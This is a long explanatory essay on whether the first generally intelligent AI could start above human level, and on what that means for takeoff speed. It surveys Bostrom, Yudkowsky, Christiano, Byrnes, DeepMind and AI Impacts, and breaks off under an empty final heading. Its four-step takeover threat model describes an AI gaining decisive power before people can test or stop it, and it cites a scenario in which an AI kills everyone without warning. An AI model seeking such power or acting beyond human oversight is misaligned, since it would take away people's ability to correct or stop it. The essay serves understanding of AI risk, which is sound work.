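# Could an AI start above human intelligence, and would that make a fast takeoff more dangerous?

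## What "starting above human level" means

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable the first generally intelligent system will be when it first runs. In one scenario, a developer switches on a system that plans and does research better than any human. No weaker version has been in use before it, so nobody has had the chance to watch a system of this kind fail at things people understand. Some writers think AI could arrive in roughly this way, or could pass through human level too quickly for anyone to react. Others expect years of AI that works about as well as competent people, with each version a little better than the last. The disagreement matters for safety because a rapid rise in ability leaves people little time to find and fix faults, and a system that starts above human level may leave them none.

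Six terms carry most of the argument:

- *Human level*: the ability to do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a competent human.
- *Human range*: the span of ability between an ordinary person and the best human, at one task or across tasks.
- *Superintelligence*: an AI that does far better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.
- *Starting capability*: how able the first generally intelligent system is when it first exists and can act.
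- *Human-level phase*: the time between an AI reaching human level and clearly exceeding it.
- *Takeoff*: the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

AI systems are unlikely to reach human level at every task at once. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They point out that current models already beat people in many respects and fall short mainly in generality, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. In this weak sense, a start above human level is close to certain. But this sense is not very interesting, since a system could read several books in seconds and still plan a research project no better than an ordinary student. The dispute is over a much stronger sense, in which the first system exceeds the best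 humans at nearly everything, including planning and research.

Genewein and colleagues define "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as a system that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. That is a far higher bar than beating the best individual. A system that only matched human experts in every field would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI. So the claim that "the first system will start high" means little unless the speaker says which humans the system is being compared with.

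### Start, growth and effect on the world

Writers often run together how high the first system starts, how fast it improves afterwards, and how fast the world changes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual vocabulary for the speed of improvement. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the growth itself as a ratio:

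Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula gives the rate of improvement but not the starting capability, which is how smart the system is when the improvement begins.

Two cases show that a high start and fast growth can each occur without the other.

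In one scenario, a laboratory trains a system and finds that it is better than every human at planning and research. Nobody manages to improve it, and it cannot improve itself, so its capability starts very high and does not grow. The laboratory's staff could study it for years, but it would be more intelligent than they are from the start.

In the other, a laboratory switches on a system about as good as a competent researcher. The system rewrites its own code and is superintelligent four days later. It started at about human level, so the staff could examine it at that level for a day or so, but its takeoff was still fast in Bostrom's sense.

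The two quantities can still affect each other. Bostrom used the term *crossover* for the point at which most of a system's further improvement comes from its own work. A system that starts beyond crossover supplies much of its own optimization power from the first day, so a high starting level may lead to fast growth unless recalcitrance rises to match.

The time a head start saves also depends on how fast ability grows. Suppose superintelligence is eight times human level, though no agreed scale exists for measuring this, and ability doubles every week. A system that starts at human level would get there in three weeks, and one that starts at twice human level would get there in two. If ability doubled every five years instead, the same head start would cut the time from fifteen years to ten. The head start removes a third of the time in both cases, but people could do much more testing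 in the five years lost than in the one week.

Takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI agents' intelligence changes, not how fast people see the world change around them, as Sarma (2017) pointed out in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He blamed the confusion on the phrase "intelligence explosion", which makes readers picture a blast. A system could become superintelligent overnight on an isolated server while the streets outside looked the same for months. Sarma also argued that a fast ("hard") takeoff would disrupt the world less than a gradual ("soft") one, because more intelligent systems act with more information and skill. Unlike his point about definitions, this claim assumes that the developers have given the systems the right values and stable goals, which people who fear a fast takeoff doubt.

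AI can become much more capable before economic measures reflect it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. (World output now doubles roughly every 25 years.) The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. The AI part can speed up gradually for years while it is too small to noticeably affect total output, then overtake the rest, so that steady technical progress appears as a sudden jump in output.

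Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects an even wider gap. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. On that view, there would be no warning in the output statistics. One of his reasons is that regulators can keep useful AI products off the market for years, but a hostile AI would act without their approval.

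Other definitions start takeoff at a different point. An analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. The *Superintelligence FAQ* calls a takeoff fast if computers go from below human ability to above it in days or weeks. Both definitions start below human level, so a leap from well below people to well above them counts as an extremely fast takeoff. Bostrom's definition starts at human level, so takeoff never begins for a system that was never at that level. Two people can therefore agree on every detail of the laboratory with the frozen system and still disagree about whether a fast takeoff took place there.

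### The argument in four steps

The case for special worry about a high start runs as follows.

1. *The start can be high.* The first generally intelligent system could exceed the best humans when it first runs, for instance if, as in a scenario of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a single training run carries it past human level.
2. *A high start brings options that humans lack.* An option is a course of action that an agent could carry out and could identify as serving its goal. A system above the human range would find some that people overlook, and perhaps some that people would not recognise as effective even if they saw them in advance.
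3. *Those options give decisive power.* The system can turn its better plans into money, control or physical means that nobody else can match.
4. *No useful human-level phase comes first.* People get no period in which to test a similar but weaker system, catch its faults and correct them.

If all four steps hold, the first such system starts acting in the world before anyone has discovered its faults, and people cannot stop it. It would cause harm only if its goals also conflict with what people want, a premise that writers in this debate often leave unstated. Sarma's well-designed systems, for example, would satisfy all four steps and do good.

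The steps are also less dependent on one another than the list suggests. The fourth can hold without the first, as in the laboratory whose ordinary system became superintelligent in four days. It can also fail when the first holds, because systems that fall short of general intelligence may still teach developers most of what they need to know. Someone can also accept the first two steps and reject the third. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that machine intelligence will level off near human level, but they insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any system. That leaves open whether those limits would constrain a superintelligence soon enough to protect anyone.

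### How the dispute developed

The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to the mid-1960s and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Good (1966). In a passage quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's explosion begins with a machine already above the human range. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often drop.

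In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff on a blog, and MIRI later published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Bostrom's 2014 book introduced the subject to a wider public. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely but that a slow one couldn't be ruled out. The reading-group guide reconstructs his argument premise by premise and gets a range of "minutes to years", which is much broader than his range for a fast takeoff. The guide gives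 reasons to doubt even that range, mainly that Bostrom offers little evidence that a project would grow explosively before crossover, or that crossover lies close to human level.

Christiano took over the gradualist case in 2018 with his post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that whenever someone can build something impressive, someone could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have had large effects. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, he still put about a one-in-three chance on a fast takeoff, which he defines as the one-year doubling happening without a four-year doubling before it.

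Yudkowsky answered him on 14 September 2021 in a Discord discussion, summarized in *MIRI Conversations*. He granted that precursors always exist. For example, an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, there was one that was almost self-sustaining. But he denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. His counterexample was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's design but have never built spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful and will close such gaps as they find them.

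This is the crux of the dispute over discontinuity, meaning a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts. The dispute is hard to settle by waiting because Christiano predicts steady growth and Yudkowsky predicts the same until a sudden end. Their predictions therefore look alike until the last moment, as the Astral Codex Ten essay notes.

Yudkowsky and Byrnes are among the writers who expect AI to arrive above human level or to pass it almost immediately. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes is a better picture than a single large step. They also cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that AI may prove a "normal technology" that societies can adapt to as they did to the internet. Someone can expect a fast transition without expecting AI to start above human level. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of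 change far faster than human institutions can handle, and rapid growth from human level would be enough to produce it.

Better definitions will remove some of this disagreement, but probably not most of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of capability gain as one of the main points that divide forecasters. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Weaker AI systems are also already in wide use, although the opening example assumed they were not. Anyone who expects a start above human level therefore has to explain why the first generally intelligent system would be more than a small step up from them.

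## How the first such system could begin above human level

For the first such system to start above human level, AI would have to jump there from the weaker systems already in use. It could jump from clearly below human level to that level or past it, or it could climb to human level slowly and jump from there. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments about AI risk, calls a jump up to human level "sudden emergence" and a jump beyond it an "explosive aftermath". Writers often describe the two together, but they need separate arguments. Self-improvement, for instance, could quickly take a system beyond human level, but it does little to explain a sudden arrival there, because a system has to be good at AI research before it can improve itself much.

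The first such system could begin above human level in four ways. A single training run might cross the whole range of human intelligence. A last missing component might make existing parts work together. Developers might have so much spare computing power that they can scale the system up at once. Or the system's other skills might be far above human level by the time its weakest skill reaches human level.

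### One training run crosses the human range

Byrnes (2025) makes the fullest recent case for this route in *Foom & Doom 1*. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, learn mainly by predicting human-written text. Byrnes thinks they will never become generally intelligent by his standard, which requires a system to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the human brain, to meet that standard eventually.

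Byrnes's evidence that such an AI is possible is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. He doesn't think its simplicity makes it easy to find. Many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

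An LLM quickly picks up a large amount of human competence by predicting human text, but Byrnes thinks this kind of imitation is naturally limited to what humans already know. A brain-like system would lack this head start and would have to build up to human understanding from scratch, much as children who grow up without a grammatical language create their own.

For years the new approach would do nothing that LLMs didn't do better, so few people would use it or notice it. To become useful, it would need to handle language and do intellectual work that LLMs cannot. Byrnes argues that anything that might block superintelligence would also have blocked the approach from reaching that point. So by the time it looked relevant, its developers would have solved nearly all of the hard problems. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and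 30 person-years of research.

Byrnes estimates the gap at zero to two years. It would be zero if a single training run were the first to pass both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. He expects a run from a random starting state to adult human level to take a couple of weeks, and he thinks about ten data-centre chips would be enough. The resulting system would start above human level in its ability to work things out, but it wouldn't know everything. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

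Byrnes compares this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. He says it took a lot of work to get the program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. The analogy has some merit, because the program trains only to beat its latest version, so nothing about reaching human level should slow its progress.

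The training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a related program that played only Go, gives an idea of the speed. A reply posted beneath *Foom & Doom 1* reads the published curve as rising from a rating of 2400 at hour 15, about the level of the thousandth-best human player, to 4000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best. These are Elo ratings, in which the gap *d* between two players predicts the stronger one's average score per game:

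Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A gap of 1,600 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.9999. So in 25 hours the program went from playing like a very strong human to a level at which its earlier self would win about one game in ten thousand.

The same case also shows that AI need not start above human level in a field just because one system passes that level quickly in training. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players in about a day, but Go programs as a whole took years to do so. Earlier programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb had come fairly close to the best players, and the original AlphaGo had already beaten those players. AlphaGo Zero was therefore not the first superhuman Go player, and it surprised people less than it would have if there had been no earlier Go software.

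Measuring progress in hours can also mislead, because it leaves out how much computation a developer needs. The reply estimates that ten times as much computation improved AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations of human Go ability. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at seven and a half, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, the reply expects a smaller gain near the level of top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole distance, the developer would need nearly 40,000 times as much computation. A team that reached skilled-human level with ten chips could probably find 300 but could not easily find 400,000, and its human-level system would already exist while it looked for them.

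Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. The rules determine who has won, a computer can play millions of games in simulation, and an opponent of exactly the right strength is always available. Nobody can score a business plan that way, because testing one takes months and real customers. Byrnes can answer that human brains learn to run companies without a perfect simulator. But they learn slowly, and his argument requires the machine to learn in weeks.

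Even a very fast training run passes through human level, and developers can save copies of the system along the way. AlphaGo Zero's developers could have stopped it at hour 20 and studied a program that played at human level. Byrnes's single run produces a first system above human level only if nobody tests or uses the intermediate versions.

### Why Byrnes needs no self-improvement

Bostrom models the speed of AI progress as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff is unusual because it assumes that recalcitrance is low all the way from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Most people who expect a similarly fast takeoff from LLMs think that AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that optimization power will rise even faster than recalcitrance as AI systems do more and more of the research.

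At the top of Byrnes's range, fifteen researchers could do the remaining 30 person-years of work in two years without help from the AI. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around LLMs, puts millions of person-years into the same gap. Fifteen people would need more than 60,000 years to do even one million, so that scenario depends on AI systems doing most of the work. Byrnes allows that a system in his scenario might also improve itself, but he thinks this would only shorten an already short period. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who has put much more weight on AI's skill at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI that good at research would be about as good at everything else, so the important jump would already have happened.

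This argument depends on the figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which Byrnes offers as a guess. The reply beneath his essay objects that LLMs arguably have a simple core too, one that a thirty-page guide could explain, yet they took many years of research to reach their current level. If the brain's algorithm is similar, the new approach would be useful and visible for years before it became superhuman.

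### A last component makes the parts work together

Some things don't work until they are complete. Software that copied a human brain would probably be like this, since a copy with 99% of the right structure might have far less than 99% of a person's abilities. If general intelligence works the same way, AI could stay clearly below human level until somebody adds the last part, then suddenly become much more capable.

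The last part can matter so much for two reasons. Perhaps only a few large insights remain, each accounting for a big share of the total progress. Or the last insight may be modest, but much else depends on it. In the second case, the parts already in place might be very strong, and the completed system would start well above human level.

LLMs show one way this might happen. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, Byrnes said that LLMs can't keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas. Most of what an LLM knows is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. What it learns during a task mostly stays in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. He contrasts this with humanity, which invented language, science and an entire economy with no outside teacher. If somebody solved this problem in a single step,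 the first AI that could learn on the job as people do would also have read more than any person could, and it would think much faster.

This route requires somebody to have built the other parts before they were useful together, which is easy to believe of LLMs because their knowledge and speed are already worth money. It also requires any poor version of the missing part to be useless, which usually isn't the case. A system that learned badly on the job would still be better than one that didn't learn at all, so companies would sell it, people would notice it, and the next version would be a smaller step up. Brain copying is an exception because a faulty copy might be useless, but few other designs obviously share this feature.

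*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives a more general reason to doubt sudden jumps. When thousands of researchers work on a problem, they split it into many smaller ones. If overall progress needs all of the pieces, solving one leaves another as the bottleneck, so even a big breakthrough has a limited effect. This argument works for every bottleneck except the last. Once researchers remove that one, nothing holds back the rest, as in the missing-component story. So the argument also needs progress on the last bottleneck to be gradual.

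Shah and colleagues consider threshold effects the best argument against their view that AI capabilities will improve without large jumps. For instance, a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. They point to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. This technique helps only models above a certain size, but at that size it just begins to outperform ordinary prompting, and average results then continue to rise smoothly. A technique can therefore become worth using at a sharp threshold without causing a jump in what the best system can do.

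### Spare computing power

A laboratory that has just trained a large AI system usually has far more hardware than it needs to run one copy. If training took 10,000 chips and each copy needs one chip, the laboratory could be running 10,000 copies the next day. It could also use the chips to run the system faster or to train a larger version.

This would be a jump from human level. Each copy might be no better than a competent researcher, but together they might come near the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which compares a machine with tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Bostrom distinguished superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from better thinking. Spare chips directly provide speed and numbers, but they provide better thinking only if larger systems of the same design are also smarter. That has been broadly true of LLMs and may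 or may not be true of whatever comes next.

If developers know how to build the system and lack only the hardware, the first version will use every chip they have. But if they have plenty of chips and lack the right idea, the first version will leave most of those chips free. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card may be enough for human-level AI at human speed, in which case the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such systems.

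AI Impacts, an organisation that studies how AI is likely to develop, finds the general argument weak. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. When somebody releases a better audio player, millions of computers can run it at once, but most of them already had one that was slightly worse, so copying spreads a small improvement without adding a jump. The same would be true of a new AI system if slightly weaker systems were already running on the same chips.

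This objection seems right. Spare computing power can make a jump in capability bigger, but something else has to cause the jump. Spare computing power would still matter a great deal after a sudden breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects. Even then, the first working version might be so inefficient that it would need all the spare hardware just to reach human level. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how efficient the new algorithm is when it first works.

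### Uneven skills

The fourth route needs no breakthrough. Many jobs require a minimum level in several skills, so a machine can take over the job only when its weakest necessary skill is good enough:

Overall level = the lowest of the necessary skills

Suppose a competent human scores 1 on every ability, and an AI scores 50 for recall, 100 for speed and 0.9 for planning. Overall, the AI is below human level. A small improvement in the next version raises planning to 1, and the AI can now do the whole job. Because it works a hundred times as fast as a person, it finishes planning that would take a person a year in less than four days.

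AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car. By the time such a car can handle every situation safely enough to go on the road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could jump when these cars become common, even though no part of the technology improved suddenly.

AI Impacts doubts that uneven skills often produce a jump, because people usually start using some of a machine's skills before the whole machine is ready. Drivers, for example, used computer navigation long before computers could drive. But AI Impacts admits that some skills can't be shared in this way. A computer's fast reactions don't help a human who is holding the wheel. Similarly, a scientist can use an AI's knowledge by asking it questions, but can't benefit from most of its speed while a human still has to check each step. If uneven skills do produce a jump, it is more likely to be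 in how fast research goes than in how much the researchers know.

In the example, the first human-level system plans no better than a competent person, so it is above human level only in the weak sense that many of its other skills are. To be above human level in the stronger sense, it would have to use its speed and memory to make better decisions. It could sometimes do this by writing a hundred plans and choosing the best, provided it can tell which is best. If its judgement is no better than an ordinary person's, the extra plans will help less than they seem to.

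### Is a general AI superhuman by definition?

In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He argues that humans fail this test, so a system that passed it could learn things that humans cannot. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagined a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in random order. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the signals would carry the same information. Yampolskiy also lists tasks that he thinks unaided humans cannot do, such as working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes.

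If a general AI can learn all of these things and humans can't, it is superhuman as soon as it exists. Yampolskiy concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing and that the debate over takeoff speed "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions".

But a definition doesn't determine what engineers will build first. Yampolskiy uses a separate term, human-level AI, for a machine that can do only what people can. If developers built one and then spent ten years turning it into an AGI in his sense, the takeoff would be slow even though his definition held. His definition also covers what an agent can learn but not how fast, so a system able to learn everything might still be worse than a student at most things when first switched on.

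Yampolskiy says that an agent that combined the skills of the AI programs of 2020 would on average outperform any person across all possible problems. That could be true, since all possible problems include a vast number that no human would ever attempt. But an agent's ability to take over a job or run a laboratory depends less on its average performance than on its weakest necessary skill. A program that could recognise faces from voices, translate a hundred languages and win at Go would be well above people on average but still unable to plan a research project.

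He also writes that an AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous if it is better than humans in a few strategic domains. This point about risk doesn't depend on the definition, and it makes the moment when AI becomes "general" less important, since AI may gain the strategic skills before or after the others.

### How rare large jumps are

Except for uneven skills, these routes require a large jump in ability. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such jumps and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In one series of chess-program ratings, a jump in 2007 equaled slightly more than five years of progress. Jumps of more than ten years were rare. The researchers had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished the search. They also reviewed arguments that AI would be different and found none convincing,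 though they consider the question open.

Their count leaves out first appearances. When a company makes its first scooter, its total goes from zero to one, which is infinitely more than all earlier progress but unimportant. AI Impacts considers whether AI might "start high" in this way on a measure that people do care about. New inventions can start well above zero on some measures. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and aeroplanes didn't have to start tiny and grow to that size. AI Impacts answers that people will already have made progress by other means on anything important. Even if the first AGI were a new kind of thing, other things would already have been able to write software or make a profit. If it were suddenly far better at those, the jump would also appear in older records of progress, where jumps are rare.

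This is good evidence against expecting a large jump at any particular moment. It bears less directly on a high start, because jumps are measured in years of past progress, and the number of years needed to skip the human range depends on how fast AI is improving. If ordinary progress were fast enough to carry AI through the human range in three years, a jump worth three years would be enough to skip it, and jumps of that size are much more common than jumps worth ten. The width of the human range therefore matters as much as the rarity of large jumps. However, the jump also has to come just below human level, and a field can have several jumps in its history without one there.

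AI Impacts also argues that a threshold in value need not produce a jump in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew at just over 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed. The first fast gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they suddenly increased explosive power for a given weight, but not obviously for a given cost. The argument is less reassuring about safety than about economics, because the bullets still suddenly fly much faster, and an AI could be superintelligent even if it were very expensive.

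### The case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues use more recent evidence, from AI itself. They assume that general abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computation, data and research effort. This assumption allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. A sudden improvement in one narrow skill wouldn't worry them much, because other weak skills would probably still stop the system from carrying out a complex plan.

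The studies that Shah and colleagues review mostly support this. One group extrapolated scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computation and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Another predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Models sometimes improve abruptly on single tasks, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. The two cases they describe involved about ten times more training computation than the previous model.

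Some abrupt improvements also come from how people score the test. Suppose a task has a hundred steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task less than once in a hundred attempts. At 99% it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Its reliability on each step has improved gradually, but anyone who looks only at finished tasks will see it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Shah and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove the problem, because people often care about finished tasks. The danger from a long plan, for example, depends on whether the whole plan works. Still, someone who measured the individual steps could see the change coming.

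Their assumption is about how ability grows with inputs, so it doesn't rule out rapid progress. If AI systems took over AI research, the amount of research might rise enormously within a few months, and ability could rise with it. That would still count as continuous, because each gain would come from more work, but people might have only weeks to deal with AI at human level.

Shah and colleagues also say that their assumption might fail if a very different kind of AI replaced the present one, and that they would then have to rethink their whole approach. On this point, they and Byrnes cite the same research, which found that two kinds of language model gain from extra computation at different rates. The DeepMind evidence shows that LLMs and similar systems tend to improve smoothly, which Byrnes could accept, since he expects the jump to come from something else. The two sides disagree about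 whether a new kind of AI is coming and how good it would be when it first attracted major funding.

### What would slow a new kind of AI down

Christiano's argument from *Takeoff Speeds* applies to new kinds of AI as well as to LLMs. As Byrnes presents it, the easy ways to make a human-level machine superhuman are to run it faster, make it larger or have many copies work together. But developers could do all of this before the machine reached human level, to make up for its remaining weaknesses. The first human-level system would then already have used up the easy gains, and further progress would be hard.

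Byrnes replies that developers can't easily increase every ingredient, so if speed isn't the obstacle, something else must be. A gradual path would need an obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent despite hundreds of person-years of further work. Byrnes can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he adds, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly become useful once somebody understood the general principle.

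According to the reply beneath his essay, inefficiency could be an obstacle. An early version might need a thousand times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best human experts, and improving the algorithm could take years. During those years it would already be better than people at some tasks. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining it with LLMs or training it partly by imitation.

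Byrnes's numbers make this more plausible. He expects brain-like AI to need a thousand times less computation than developers used to train LLMs in 2022. A version a thousand times less efficient would cost about as much to train as GPT-4, which several companies could afford. So one of them might well have a working system long before anyone could train one on a gaming card. Byrnes expects researchers to fix the worst inefficiencies early, while the approach is still obscure and cheap to work on. That may happen if the work stays obscure, but it is much less likely if a large company sees an early result and scales it up.

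Byrnes defended his general position again in July 2026, in a note he added to the essay. He thinks it is somewhat misleading to claim that LLM algorithms have improved through a long series of small steps. To the extent that they have, he says, it is because LLMs depend so heavily on data and computation, which brain-like AI would not. This answers part of the efficiency objection, but only if he is right about how little computation the new approach needs.

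He has become more careful about what he says about LLMs. In the interview with Liron, he said he no longer says they will "plateau", because they will keep improving in some respects, as chess programs have. He also conceded that what they can do now would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier. He still expects them to fall short of the human brain in certain ways. He also expects either catastrophe or utopia to come before AI takes most people's jobs.

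If LLMs gradually become generally intelligent, a brain-like system would not be the first AI at human level, however suddenly it appeared. Byrnes allows for this possibility and says his concern is the world after brain-like AI arrives. Such a system could still leap far ahead of everything else, but people would already be using human-level AI and have some experience of how it goes wrong.

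## How wide the human range is, and whether a new system could skip it

AI can skip human level only if a single improvement is larger than the human range. If an ordinary person and a genius are close together on the scale of possible minds, a modest improvement would be enough. If they are far apart, AI will probably cross the range in several steps, and people will work with systems at various levels within it.

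Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for a narrow range in May 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He drew a scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left end and the line continues far to the right, whereas everyday experience suggests a scale that runs from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He called the distance between the two men "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, but a chimpanzee's brain differs from both men's far more than theirs differ from each other.

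The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end of the scale for something like a computer the size of a planet. He thinks minds could be much smarter than Einstein because human brains are so badly suited to science. They evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and people need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

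The diagram therefore illustrates two claims, that Einstein is close to the village idiot in intelligence and that much better minds are possible. Many readers also took it as a forecast that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly. That forecast depends on the further assumption that a small difference between two brains would take little engineering work to close.

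### How long machines took to cross the range

AI Impacts checked the forecast against history. For several tasks, it looked up when a machine first performed about as well as a human beginner and when one first matched or beat the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
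| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record. A program from 1957 seems to have played at about 800, though this figure comes from a book that gives no source. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts instead dates the point when programs passed the best humans to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902.

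These figures imply that chess programs gained about 43 points a year as they crossed the human range. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but progress doesn't seem to have slowed or sped up much at the level of the best humans. Programs took half a century to reach that level because the human range was wide.

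The other dates are less certain. Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television in 1956, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that it played at least as well as a beginner. If machines reached that level as late as 1961, the crossing took 33 years. It ended when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses informed guesses for the early programs, because they didn't play in tournaments.

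StarCraft is a fast strategy video game. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) counts from the game's release in 1998, because people who write programs to play it told him that beating a new player was possible from the start. He counts to the point when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's standings. There were probably stronger players, so crossing the full human range may have taken longer than 21 years.

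Labelling photographs is the exception. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a program gets five guesses at the label for each one. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task without training, and their median score was 81%. The best trained person on record got 94.9%. Programs passed the untrained level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015. But hardly anyone practises labelling photographs. If thousands of people had competed at it for decades, the best of them might have been much better, and programs would have needed longer to pass them.

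Historical records generally make it hard to measure how long AI programs took to cross the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that developers sometimes test a program only against experts, so nobody can tell when it passed beginners.

Even so, a crossing that takes decades is much slower than the sudden one people read into Yudkowsky's diagram. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that the human range is large compared with the range of ability below it, at least on tasks people care about. It cites a 1957 study which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. It also reports that in one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

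AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games and that general intelligence may differ, partly because training may matter less for it. A chess champion differs from a beginner in years of practice as well as talent, so the human range in chess includes a lot of learned skill. The range of general reasoning ability could be narrower.

### Why similar brains prove little

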